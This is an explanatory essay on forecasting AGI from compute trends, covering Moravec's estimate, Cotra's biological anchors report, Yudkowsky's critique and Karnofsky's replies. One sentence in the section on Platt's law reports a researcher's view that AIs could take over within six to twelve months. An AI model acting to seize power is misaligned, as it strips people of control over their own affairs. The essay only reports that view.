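# Can AGI Be Dated Without Knowing How Much Compute It Needs?

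## What a compute-based forecast of AGI calculates

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Some forecasts date its arrival by estimating how much computation a machine would need to think as well as a person. The amount of computation that money can buy grows along a fairly regular curve, so these forecasts expect AGI to become possible around the year the curve reaches the required amount. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) objected that people know almost nothing about the required amount, while the forecasters he criticised think a rough figure is enough.

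These forecasts measure computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single addition or multiplication of the kind computers do on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second. The distinction matters because a computer fast enough to run a neural network may be too slow to train it in a reasonable time. Running a network means passing an input through it to get an answer. Training it means showing it an enormous number of examples and adjusting its parameters, the numerical settings inside it, along the way, which takes far more computation. *Biological Anchors* (2022), Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post about one such forecast, gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Training GPT-3 on the fairly modest machine that can run it would have taken tens or hundreds of years. Training compute is the total number of operations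 used in training, about 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3. Forecasters compare these totals in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten.

Researchers also learn to get the same result from fewer operations. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured this in 2020 by retraining successive image classifiers until each matched AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. The best network of 2019 needed about 44 times less training compute than AlexNet. This fall in the compute needed for a fixed level of performance is called algorithmic progress. Effective compute is the physical compute of a training run multiplied by the efficiency gain since some base year. For example, a run that uses 10²⁴ FLOP with methods ten times as efficient as those of 2020 has an effective compute of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2020 terms.

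The forecast then looks for the first year t in which

C(t) ≥ R(t)

C(t) is the training compute that the best-funded project could buy in year t, which equals dollars spent times FLOP per dollar. R(t), the compute requirement, is the training compute needed to produce AGI with the methods known in year t. It falls as methods improve, so if A(t) is the gain from algorithmic progress since 2020, then R(t) = R(2020) / A(t). Holding R at its 2020 value and multiplying C by A, which converts physical compute into effective compute, gives the same crossing year.

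Because the curves move exponentially, an error in R, the amount of compute AGI requires, shifts the forecast date less than one might expect. If the gap between affordable and required compute closes tenfold every three years, getting R wrong by a factor of ten moves the date by only three years. This tolerance for error is a large part of the method's appeal, and it makes a rough estimate of R look good enough to try.

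### Moravec's 1988 forecast

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, made nearly the barest possible version of the calculation in his book *Mind Children*. He began with the retina, whose computations neuroscientists understood in more detail than those of the rest of the brain, and worked from there to about 10¹³ operations a second for a whole brain. He then extended the historical growth of computing power and found that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010. In Yudkowsky's retelling, Moravec concedes that he may be off by an order of magnitude in one figure or another, but adds that even two such errors in the same direction would shift the date by only seven years or so. (That implies machines doubling in speed roughly once a year.)

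Moravec very nearly got the hardware right. Yudkowsky notes that a machine of the speed he projected arrived in 2008, but AGI did not arrive with it. Whether the forecast failed depends on what Moravec was dating, and readers of Yudkowsky's essay have disagreed about that. In the essay, Moravec projects "strong AI", an older term for roughly the same thing as AGI, for around 2010. But the essay is an imaginary dialogue in which Yudkowsky wrote Moravec's lines, so it is poor evidence of what Moravec actually claimed. He may have been dating only a machine with the brain's raw speed, and not how long people would then take to write a mind for it. On that reading the forecast did not fail, but it was about computers rather than AGI.

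10¹³ operations a second is a speed for running a mind that already exists, and it leaves out the work of developing one. That work is hard to measure in any unit when programmers write the program by hand, but when researchers train their systems, much of it can be measured in FLOP.

### Cotra's requirement

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, tried to estimate that number in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which she circulated as a draft. In the post announcing it, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that the particular estimates were "very much in flux" and that the conclusions did not yet reflect the foundation's institutional view.

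Transformative AI (TAI) is AI with an economic effect comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. That is a different event from AGI, though Astral Codex Ten guesses that it would probably take a system about as smart as people. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, used Cotra's report in Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) to think about a different target, AI that could automate essentially all the human work behind scientific and technological advance. Cotra narrowed the question to a single trained model, many copies of which would together have the transformative effect. *Grokking bioanchors* (2022), from Epoch AI, explains that she asked when a project might be able to afford the computation to train it. Her forecast, like Moravec's, is therefore strictly a date for when there will be enough computing, but she also counts the computing needed to search for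 the program.

Cotra's forecast assumes, according to Rohin Shah's 2020 newsletter summary, that training a model that uses about as much computation as a human brain would likely result in transformative AI. Joseph Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's, had estimated that the brain performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, each firing about once a second, and counting each firing as about one FLOP gives roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the middle of that range. Cotra took 10¹⁵ as her central estimate and multiplied it by ten, because the things people build tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. The AI model in her forecast therefore uses about 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the time in which it takes in as much data as a person does in one second (three or four words, if it is reading).

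To get from running to training she used this relation:

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. P is the number of parameters. Networks of a given type do a fairly constant number of operations per parameter, so Cotra used the usual ratios to infer P from F. She got about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. K·P^α is the number of data points the model must be trained on, which rises with the model's size. Cotra estimated the exponent α at about 0.8, based on theory and the behaviour of existing models.

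H, the effective horizon length, is roughly how much experience a model must go through before anyone can tell whether a change to it was an improvement. This is immediate when a model is learning to predict the next word, but may take years when it is learning to run a company. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and thought every value from one second to several years plausible. H could be long because evolution selected people for, among other things, the ability to pick up new skills over months and years, and a model may need practice on that scale to acquire the same ability. H could be short because human trainers can reward promising behaviour without waiting for its results, and skills learned over short periods may carry over to long ones. Her example was OpenAI's system for the video game Dota, which became very strong with a horizon of about two minutes, even though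 a game lasts about 20.

She split the range into three parts, each a thousand times longer than the one before, and treated each as a separate hypothesis. The short horizon runs from one second to 1,000 seconds (median 32 seconds), the medium one from there to a million seconds (median about nine hours), and the long one up to a billion seconds (median about a year). Their median compute requirements are 10³¹, 3 × 10³⁴ and 10³⁸ FLOP, respectively. For the short horizon, a 32-second data point at 10¹⁶ FLOP a second takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so 10³¹ FLOP is enough for about 30 trillion data points.

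These are the "neural network" anchors. A biological anchor is an estimate of the compute requirement that starts from a biological quantity. Cotra added three more anchors, which she had thought about less.

The lifetime anchor treats growing up as the training run. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs 10²⁴ FLOP in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Cotra multiplied this figure by roughly a thousand, partly because babies may be born with knowledge that evolution built in and partly because models need much more data than children. By her count, GPT-3 was trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text.

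The evolution anchor, at the other extreme, counts the computation performed by every nervous system since the first neurons. That period lasted about 10¹⁶ seconds, with some 10²¹ animals alive at any moment. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor's nervous system performed about as much computation as a nematode worm's, 10,000 FLOP/s. Multiplying the three numbers gives 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The genome anchor still assumes a long horizon and a model that takes as much compute to run as a brain, but it sets the number of parameters to the number of bytes in the human genome, about 750 million. The rationale is that evolution searched through compact genomes rather than whole brains. The median is 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Cotra doubted that researchers could design such an architecture quickly. She also pointed out that a mouse's genome is about as long as a person's. If genome size determined how much compute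 training takes, a model that learns new video games about as fast as people do should have cost about $2 million to train in 2020, and nobody had one.

Before combining the six anchors, Cotra adjusted each one using evidence from past training runs. The largest training run of 2019, for DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar, used about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million. If that much compute had been enough for transformative AI, some company would presumably have built it. Cotra therefore gave no probability to requirements below 10²³ FLOP and lowered the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

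| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median requirement with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32, times about 1,000 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized model, data points of seconds to minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-sized running cost, genome-sized parameter count, horizon of years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized model, data points of hours to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
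| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized model, data points of weeks to years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | no estimate | 10% |

Summaries of the report give different numbers. Astral Codex Ten lists 10³⁰, 10³³ and 10³⁶ FLOP for the three horizons, and Epoch AI lists their weights as 15%, 30% and 20%.

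Cotra set the weights from the top down. She first gave about a 90% probability that the evolution anchor's compute, or less, would suffice, because machine learning had already matched some animal abilities, such as recognising objects, with vastly less computation than evolution took to produce them. She gave about 80% to the long-horizon network's compute or less, because she regarded that hypothesis as a cautious default. She then divided the 80% among the hypotheses it covered, according to how plausible each seemed.

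### What a project can afford

The other curve has three inputs, the first of which is hardware. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, and Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years and level off after falling by about six orders of magnitude. This was slightly optimistic, since the price had recently been halving every three or four years.

She assumed that spending on a training run would follow the existing trend to $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years up to a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. For comparison, the Manhattan Project cost about 0.5% of American GDP at its height, according to Astral Codex Ten.

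Cotra acknowledged that she gave algorithmic progress the least attention. In Hernandez and Brown's data, the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, because image classification is a narrow problem with a clear benchmark that many people were working on directly, whereas nobody can optimise a transformative model directly before one exists. She also capped the total gain at a hundredfold for the anchors that required the least compute and a hundred-thousandfold for the evolution anchor. Later data differed more from this assumption than from any of her others. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026) puts actual progress at about threefold a year, compared with the roughly 1.3-fold she assumed.

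These numbers are enough to work out by hand when affordable compute reaches the requirement. The price of compute halves twice between 2020 and 2025, so a dollar then buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and the billion-dollar run of 2025 gets 4 × 10²⁶. After that, rising budgets and falling prices multiply affordable compute by about 1.9 a year. The medium-horizon requirement starts at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP in 2020 and halves every two years until about 2040, when it reaches 3 × 10³¹, the thousandfold reduction at which Cotra caps the decline. Affordable compute reaches that level in 2043. (The ceiling on spending delays this by less than a year.) The same calculation for the lifetime anchor gives 2028, so the choice of anchor moves the date by 15 years even with every other trend held to Cotra's values.

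Cotra did this with a full probability distribution for each anchor, then combined the results according to the weights. This gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. The figure for 2100 is well below 100% partly because she assumed that transformative AI would not come this century if none of the anchors was large enough. She also thought the model's probabilities were too high for early dates, when regulation or some other unforeseen obstacle could intervene, and too low for late ones, by which time researchers would probably have found routes other than scaling up the methods of 2020.

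The median is fairly stable under moderate changes. In 2022 Alexander cut the spending ceiling to a tenth, slowed economic growth and the fall in hardware prices, restored a faster rate of algorithmic progress and adjusted the weights to his own taste. Together, these changes moved Astral Codex Ten's median only from 2052 to about 2065, though some of them offset others.

Cotra forecasts hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency by extrapolating measured past trends and adjusting them by judgement, so these forecasts can go wrong as any extrapolation can. She could not extrapolate the compute requirement, because nobody had trained a transformative model. Her estimate of it uses measurements of synapse counts, genome length and how data scales with model size, but no measurement connects these to transformative AI or shows which of six hypotheses, spread over thirteen orders of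 magnitude, is right. With the uncertainty within each hypothesis included, the combined distribution spans more than twenty orders of magnitude, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022), which adds that Cotra spent most of her time on this distribution and relatively little on the other inputs.

Cotra was open about how much of this was judgement. She gave a 10% probability to every anchor being too low, but thought 25% was also defensible. She gave an 80% probability to AGI needing no more compute than the long-horizon network, but could see how someone might put it near one third. A forecaster who did so would put about two thirds of the probability on requirements of around 10⁴¹ FLOP or more, and could accept all her trends while putting the median decades later.

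## The argument that dating AGI requires knowing how to build it

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky argues that nobody's judgement of the compute requirement is worth much, however carefully they reach it. He speaks through a character called Eliezer, who argues with imagined versions of Moravec and Open Philanthropy. These opponents also make some good points.

### Three factors and one graph

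Yudkowsky argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available over time, how fast people learn about cognition and algorithms, and how much computing power AGI takes at each level of that knowledge. Available computing power, which has grown steadily for decades, is easy to plot, but nobody has a good way to plot knowledge. He gives counting published papers as an example of a silly measure. He thinks people know almost nothing about how much computing power AGI would take at a given level of knowledge, and that ignorance of any one of the three factors is enough to ruin the forecast.

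He gives no formula, but he is in effect writing the compute requirement in year t as

R(t) = f(K(t))

K(t) is what researchers know in year t, and f(K(t)) is the compute they would need to build AGI with that knowledge. Cotra's figures for 2020 are estimates of f for what researchers knew that year. Her assumed rate of algorithmic progress then has to account for all the effects of later discoveries on the compute needed.

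Discoveries about how to build AGI could greatly reduce the compute it needs. Yudkowsky imagines a researcher in 1960 who has a limitless computer but knows very little about how minds work. For that person, the quick route to AGI that used the least compute might have been to pit computer programs against each other in a huge evolutionary tournament until smart ones appeared, which would take about 10⁴³ operations. At the other extreme, he imagines a textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995. The amount of compute AGI needs therefore depends on who is building it and what they know.

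Yudkowsky is confident that, with enough knowledge, AGI could be built with less compute than the human brain uses. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain can do very few steps in sequence and has to do an enormous number in parallel. A fast serial machine can imitate a parallel one by working through the operations in turn, but a parallel machine can't in general imitate a fast serial one, so some tasks that take a brain a lot of computation should need much less on a chip. He adds that the brain's computation is about half a million times less energy-efficient than thermodynamics allows, and that evolution has had much less time to refine general intelligence than to refine neurons. The energy figure is the weaker support, since a machine can waste energy on each operation and still make good use of the operations.

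Holden Karnofsky answered the essay that December in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He separates what is possible in principle from what people are likely to manage soon, and would not bet on people building AGI in the coming decades with software well over 100 times as efficient as the brain. He and Yudkowsky disagree about how far the compute requirement will have fallen by a given year, which Yudkowsky thinks nobody can graph.

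The directions of the curves are easier to know than their positions. Available hardware rises and required hardware falls, because knowledge accumulates. At some point the curves cross, which is enough to predict that somebody will build AGI, but not when. Yudkowsky compares Moravec to a man who looks for his keys under the streetlight because he can see better there. Moravec based his forecast on the retina because he understood it well enough to estimate its computation, but he needed to estimate how much hardware future engineers would require.

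The imaginary Moravec has a decent reply. He says his estimate might be off by one order of magnitude but surely not by three, and that even three orders is only ten years of hardware growth. So uncertainty about a factor does not by itself make a date useless, and the effect depends on how large the uncertainty is. At three years per order of magnitude, an uncertainty of three orders makes the date uncertain by nine years, and one of twenty, about the span of Cotra's combined distribution, makes it uncertain by sixty.

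Yudkowsky therefore needs the strong claim that people know almost nothing about how much compute AGI requires, and he makes it. He tells Moravec that the brain's speed is a single data point about how much computation evolution used, with methods very alien to ours. Engineers could use less than that or more. To put the median at 2010, someone would have to believe the two are about equally likely, and Yudkowsky denies that they are.

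Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented below the essay, thought hardware still deserved its central place because the compute that goes into AI has grown by many orders of magnitude, and the human labour by only a few. More compute also produces knowledge, since it lets researchers run more experiments. If that effect is strong, K is less independent of compute than Yudkowsky suggests, though f remains as unknown as before. Adam Shimi, an AI alignment researcher, replied that compute may be the next best thing for estimating a date and still not be any good.

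### A known slope and an unknown threshold

Yudkowsky had earlier joked that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. He calls this Moore's Law of Mad Science, after the law about the steady growth of computing power. If aliens confirmed that it was exactly true, people would know they had a worsening problem, but they could not work out when the world would end, because they have no idea what the minimum IQ is today.

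Suppose somebody estimates that destroying the world currently takes an IQ of 200 and that the smartest living people have about 190. If the threshold drops one point every 18 months, it will reach them in 15 years. The arithmetic and the rate are right, but the date is worthless because the estimate of 200 has no basis. If the true figure is 220, the answer is 45 years.

Yudkowsky says that care cannot fix this mistake. A forecaster could find five ways to guess the highest IQ on Earth and three ways to guess the dangerous level, put wide intervals around each guess, and mix the resulting distributions, but the result would still be worthless. He is thinking of Cotra's report, which has several anchors and broad probabilities. He worries that a long report full of alternative calculations makes readers trust the result more, when the acknowledged uncertainty should have led its author to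 discard the model.

The comparison holds only as far as Cotra's anchors resemble the made-up 200. She at least gave a reason for hers, arguing that if evolution produced intelligence with a certain amount of computation, a similar search by people might do it with a similar amount. The two sides dispute whether that argument connects the biological figure to AGI at all, and the IQ joke doesn't settle that. Yudkowsky makes another comparison that addresses the connection directly.

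Yudkowsky argues that matching the brain's consumption of a resource is not a valid way to date AGI. If it worked for computation, it should also work for energy. But the brain runs on about 20 watts, which engineers could supply before there were any computers, so dating AGI by energy would put its arrival far too early.

The obvious objection to comparing watts is that brains and computers use energy in very different ways. Brains turn food into a chemical fuel and use it to pump ions across the membranes of neurons, whereas chips switch electric currents through transistors. Yudkowsky agrees, and expects brains and AGI to differ just as much in how they use computation. People dismiss the comparison of watts because they know something about how brains and computers use energy. They know very little about how the brain uses computation or how the first AGI will, and he thinks the comparison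 of FLOP looks respectable only because of this ignorance. He predicts that someone who learned the details would give up on the comparison, so a forecaster should allow for that now.

Karnofsky replies that he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if the evidence for it looked like the evidence for compute. He would want a measure that excluded gratuitously wasted power, and AI would have to get systematically better as it used more power by that measure. AI's power use would also have to have come within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's just as AI began to succeed at things like vision and speech recognition. It would also help if AI had begun to show insect-like abilities at roughly an insect's level of power. Even then, he would want to know that no better measure was available, and he thinks compute is a better one because extra power is mainly used for extra computation.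 He also finds it more plausible that scientists will roughly match the brain's efficiency in software than in hardware.

This seems to me the right kind of answer, because it replaces a general principle about resources with a question about which resources track ability. But in Karnofsky's account, they still track it only loosely. A measured relation between compute and performance shows that more compute helps, but one could know that relation precisely without knowing where on it AGI lies. Even the comparison with insects is disputed. In an imagined 1988 exchange by Yudkowsky, Eliezer tells Moravec that if matching evolution's computation were enough, the supercomputers of the day should have been better at matching the vision and agility of spiders.

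### The dilemma

The three-factor argument explains why the missing requirement matters, but it leaves open how anyone might find it. Shimi's comments below *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* supply an answer. Written out as premises, the argument is:

1. To date AGI from the growth of compute, a forecaster must know roughly how much compute AGI requires.
2. A forecaster can learn the requirement only from a method, meaning a procedure that would produce AGI if it had enough compute.
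3. Whoever has a method knows how to build AGI, and is therefore close to building it.

Forecasters have no basis for dating AGI until they know how to build it, and by then AGI is nearly here and the forecast is no longer much use.

Yudkowsky argues at length for the first premise and gives reasons for the second. Only Shimi states the third explicitly, in a few sentences to Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress. Shimi called it the more general argument for why "the trick" in the essay's subtitle never works. Elsewhere in the thread, he told readers to treat his interpretations with caution and said he was explaining what he took Yudkowsky's point to be, not arguing that Yudkowsky was right.

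The history of AI gives the second premise some support. Moravec could not have known that training would take most of the computation, though neglecting it looks like an elementary oversight today. Yudkowsky points out that in 1988 people programmed a chess machine to search through possible moves and then ran it, perhaps after a little tuning. Nobody used millions of times as much computation to prepare the program as to run it. Neural networks of more than about three layers did not train properly at the time. Moravec's estimate was wrong because he had the wrong method in mind, and the right one did not yet exist.

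Little had changed by 2007, when the leading entry in the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict how people would rate films, averaged the outputs of 107 separate models. According to Yudkowsky, the team didn't put the same computation into one bigger model because there was no standard way at the time to get better results by giving a single model much more compute. Asking how much training compute AGI required would have made little sense to most people in the field, since their methods could not have used that compute.

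He expects Cotra's quantities to become outdated in the same way. If the first AGI has a large component that isn't a neural network, her counts of parameters and training examples may not describe it at all. Widening the intervals around her estimates is unlikely to cover this error, because the real system may not have the quantities being estimated.

Shimi reads Yudkowsky's argument as applying to any estimate of AGI's compute requirement by someone who doesn't know how to build AGI, even though Yudkowsky's title and most of his examples are about brains and evolution. Kokotajlo told Shimi that he used Cotra's framework without restricting himself to her six anchors, and entered his own probabilities for different amounts of compute. Shimi answered that the objection still applied, because the forecaster had to find out what resources AGI would take.

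The word "method" must mean different things in the last two premises. Knowing a procedure that would work might be enough to learn the requirement, even if the procedure needs far too much compute to try, but being close to AGI takes a procedure that is nearly feasible to run. Yudkowsky's researcher of 1960 already knew to try an evolutionary tournament and could roughly estimate the compute it needed, yet was nowhere near AGI. Karnofsky and Cotra rely on this difference when they say that a method requiring a great deal of compute can at least give an upper bound on the requirement.

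### How much warning Yudkowsky expects

Yudkowsky himself does not argue that knowing how to build AGI would mean it is near. When he discusses timing, he mostly generalises from people's poor record of predicting new technology. His character Eliezer says that estimates of AGI's date probably won't narrow until AGI is quite close and people start to guess correctly how it will be built. He describes the two as happening together but doesn't say that one must lead to the other.

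He says good timing is possible only about two years ahead, and often less. Some people foresaw heavier-than-air flight before 1903 and nuclear weapons before 1945, but they did not foresee the years. In both cases, he says, some people thought two years beforehand that it would take another fifty, and others had announced it decades too early. Likewise, someone could worry for years about an eventual pandemic without being able to say, even in October 2019, that it would start in November.

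Two inventions and a pandemic are not much evidence for a limit of specifically two years, and Yudkowsky treats the limit as a rule of thumb. He thinks anyone without special knowledge should have a general policy that works with at most two years' warning, and should expect even less warning if they aren't watching the signs closely.

He does allow for special knowledge, which he calls a "Thielian secret" after the investor Peter Thiel. This is something important that a few people have worked out before there is enough evidence to convince everyone else. A few leading neural-network researchers had such a secret some years before deep learning took over the field, and he thinks only they could have predicted that change. Some laboratory may already know how to build AGI more cheaply than outsiders suppose, and its researchers could then date it better than outsiders can. His position is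 therefore less absolute than the dilemma, because it allows some people to know a method early, though most forecasters won't be among them and may not be able to tell who is.

Yudkowsky would expect anyone who really knew how to time AGI to be able to make bold predictions about the nearer future too. If Cotra's model is solid enough to produce a median of 2050, he thinks it should also make striking predictions about the years before then. The imaginary OpenPhil objects that giving a very wide distribution hardly counts as timing AGI, and that Yudkowsky must have an implicit distribution with a median of his own. He admits that he must have one, but he thinks an honest forecaster will treat such probabilities as intuitive and not expect them to be very good. He prefers that to equally vague probabilities with a calculation behind them.

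I think OpenPhil has the stronger argument here. A distribution spread over most of a century is compatible with a wide range of near-term events, so its author can reasonably decline to predict them. The demand for near-term predictions has more force against someone who gives a narrow range of years.

### Why he still expects AGI well before 2050

Yudkowsky has doubts about when AGI will come but is still confident that it will come eventually. Human brains show that general intelligence is possible, people keep trying to build it, and they are making progress, if slowly. One can know all of this without knowing the design, who will build it or how much compute it will need. He thinks a good futurist picks out the few facts about the future that do not depend on the details, and that these include AGI's eventual arrival but not its date.

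Yudkowsky's belief that AGI will come well before 2050 is harder to reconcile with the rest of his argument. He declines to name a median year because he thinks putting a number on his intuition might make it worse, but he concedes that he behaves like someone whose median is well before 2050. He also gives a reason to expect Cotra's date to be too late. Researchers look for the cheapest and earliest way to reach a goal, so they will find a less expensive route rather than wait thirty years to train her brain-sized network with the methods of 2020. That route might depend on a major shift like the one to deep learning, or on a smaller advance such as a better way to train a large network in separate pieces.

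For readers who insist on biological anchors, Yudkowsky offers a version of this argument in their own terms. Estimates of the compute AGI needs fall between two extremes, the compute used by evolution and the compute needed to run a single brain. When researchers learned to train networks by gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the error, the estimate moved about ten orders of magnitude from the evolutionary figure towards the single brain. More knowledge should move it further in the same direction. Yudkowsky openly regards this as a clever argument for getting people from a bad starting point to a slightly better answer.

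OpenPhil asks Yudkowsky why the same reasoning would not have misled him in 1988. Moravec had estimated the computation of a brain, and Yudkowsky thinks engineers will eventually need less than that, so he ought to have told Moravec to expect AGI before 2010. Yudkowsky replies that the criticism has some weight, and that he reasoned in much this way as a teenager, when he had a T-shirt spray-painted with "Singularity 2005" at a science fiction convention. He now thinks the right answer to Moravec was "I don't know". The episode shows that one learns little from the direction of change alone, because the compute requirement was falling then too, but neither man knew how high it had started.

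OpenPhil objects that Yudkowsky has called Cotra's compute figure both almost uninformative and predictably too high, and asks him to choose. If her method would work with roughly the compute she estimates, the true requirement probably does not exceed her figure. The figure could then be called too high, since someone will probably find a method that needs less compute, but it would still be informative. If her method might not work with any feasible amount of compute, the figure is uninformative, but then there is no reason to think that the true requirement is lower.

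Yudkowsky has Eliezer agree that there is "some justice to that" and revise his opinion. Eliezer now claims that the biological estimate, taken on its own terms, provides very little information about when AGI will arrive. Separately, based on his own model of the world, he claims that Cotra's dates are too late.

The revision removes the contradiction, but it also removes much of the support for the early date. The argument about routes that need less compute shows that the requirement will fall, but turning that into a year requires knowing where the requirement starts. Yudkowsky rejects Cotra's starting point and supplies no other, so his view that her dates are too late rests on a model he hasn't described and an intuition he prefers not to quantify. He may well have been right, but a reader could accept everything he says about the requirement and still have no reason to share his date.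 Karnofsky makes a similar complaint about the idea that a new kind of method will have taken over by 2040. Deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs of the previous decade, and he thinks methods changed more often before 2012 probably because the field was making so little progress.

Modesty didn't require Yudkowsky to move towards Cotra's median. He gives the argument that it did to a character called Humbali, who reasons that an early median is a confident one because it concentrates the probability in fewer years, so anybody who admits he might be wrong should spread his probability out and end up closer to 2050. Yudkowsky replies with a forecaster whose median is 50,000 years away. Her probability is spread far more thinly than Humbali's, but she is also about 99% sure that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years, which even Humbali finds overconfident. Doubt about one's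 own view is no reason to prefer a later date unless there is some independent reason to think the later date is a good default. This also counts against Yudkowsky, since doubt about Cotra's estimate is no reason to prefer an earlier one.

### Platt's law

Yudkowsky also teases Cotra for arriving, in 2020, at a date of 2050. Decades earlier, the writer Charles Platt had observed that forecasts of strong AI always put it thirty years away. The science fiction author Vernor Vinge knew of this remark when he said in a 1993 speech that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, though he also gave a more careful range of 2005 to 2030. Yudkowsky suggests that thirty years is what sounds reasonable to people, and that a model with enough adjustable assumptions will tend to produce it.

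Karnofsky thinks the fit is looser than that. His own median, which drew on Cotra's report, was forty years away, and several people he knew had read the same analysis and arrived at fifteen years or less. He also doesn't think a trend line through past forecasts would run close to thirty years. A commenter on his reply fitted one and found that it did predict a longer wait, but the median was 25 years once he left out forecasts of dates after 2100. As a half-serious rule, then, the law fits the forecasts people had collected by 2021 quite well.

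Karnofsky also argues, more interestingly, that resembling old forecasts would not count much against Cotra's. If AGI arrives around the middle of the century or sooner, people who said "a few decades" in the 1980s and 1990s did well, especially compared with the general public, most of whom gave the subject no thought. Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 would look impressive, even more so if Yudkowsky is right to expect AGI early.

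Some prominent forecasters now expect much shorter timelines than the habitual thirty years. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz also notes that there are many sceptics.

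Shimi thought from the start that Platt's law was irrelevant. He wrote that Yudkowsky's arguments would be unaffected even if nobody had ever predicted that AGI was thirty years away. A forecaster who bases a five-year prediction on how much compute AGI needs still has to know that amount.

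## The reply that a requirement can be bounded without a method

Anyone who knows one way to do a job with a lot of compute knows roughly the most compute the job will need, even if somebody later finds a way that uses less. Karnofsky (2021) defends Cotra's forecast on these grounds in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, published on 18 November 2021, shortly before Yudkowsky's essay appeared. He agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard of the forecast but still thinks it is useful.

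The calculation assumes that a model will learn the hardest human tasks by blind trial and error in one enormous training run. Karnofsky concedes that developers will almost certainly not build transformative AI that way. He expects narrow systems for jobs like translation and voice recognition to come first. Their success would bring in money, attention and data for broader systems, until some combination of systems could automate enough scientific work to be transformative. He also doubts that computing power is the only obstacle. A developer has to hire researchers, run experiments and, perhaps hardest of all, find a way to let the model attempt the important tasks a huge number of times.

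Karnofsky contrasts this with climate modelling. Climate modellers estimate every major factor that could affect the temperature, so their result is a best guess at the temperature itself. Cotra leaves out identifiable factors that will almost certainly matter. Karnofsky therefore uses her figures to judge how late transformative AI could be before he would find the delay surprising, rather than treating her median as the most likely year.

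### Why a better method can only bring the date forward

Suppose some wasteful method, already known, would produce AGI with B FLOP. The compute requirement then can't be more than B. In the notation used earlier,

R(t) ≤ B, so C(t) reaches R(t) no later than it reaches B.

Once a project can obtain B, it can build AGI the wasteful way, unless somebody has already built it with less compute. Yudkowsky stresses that nobody yet knows the method that will produce AGI. The bound still holds, because a new method would change the date only if it needed less compute, and then AGI would come sooner.

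The same reasoning gives a minimum probability for any year:

P(AGI by year t) ≥ P(the wasteful method works) × P(a project carries it out by year t if nobody finds a cheaper way, given that it works)

For example, if there is a 60% chance that the method works, and an 80% chance that, if it does, a project will have carried it out by 2060, the probability of AGI by 2060 is at least 48%. Methods that nobody has thought of can only raise that figure. The last step of Shimi's dilemma also doesn't apply to the wasteful method, since researchers may know it for decades before anyone can afford to try it.

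Cotra had made the argument herself, in a part of her report about transformative AI arriving by a different path. Karnofsky quotes it at length in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. She writes that by the time a project can afford the route she describes, somebody will plausibly have taken that route or a cheaper one. She applies this to an economic transition driven by many separate technologies and to AI that doesn't descend from today's machine learning. So if her analysis is right, her probabilities should be too low.

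She says this holds only if local search, which improves a model by small steps as gradient descent does, can find a transformative model at all. She must also be right about when projects could afford it.

Karnofsky therefore complains that Yudkowsky gives a false impression of the report. The OpenPhil character in Yudkowsky's dialogue is sure that people will build AGI with deep learning, whereas Cotra's argument allows for a paradigm change. Karnofsky grants that Yudkowsky may expect an entirely different path to arrive sooner than Cotra does, but says that Yudkowsky mostly accuses her of ignoring that possibility rather than arguing that it will come early.

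### How Cotra turned the bound into a central estimate

Cotra's calculation leaves out routes to transformative AI that would need less compute, which on its own would be a reason to move her median earlier. She kept the median as a "rough central estimate" because she thought the calculation also left out things that could delay transformative AI.

She expected the obstacles to matter more in early years such as 2025, when a project that could pay for the computing might still lack the data or need to pass robustness tests. She expected the shortcuts to matter more by later years such as 2075. Some of her technical advisers remained fairly confident that her figures were too low. They gave more weight than she did to the anchors that required less computing, and they were surer of the argument about routes that needed less of it.

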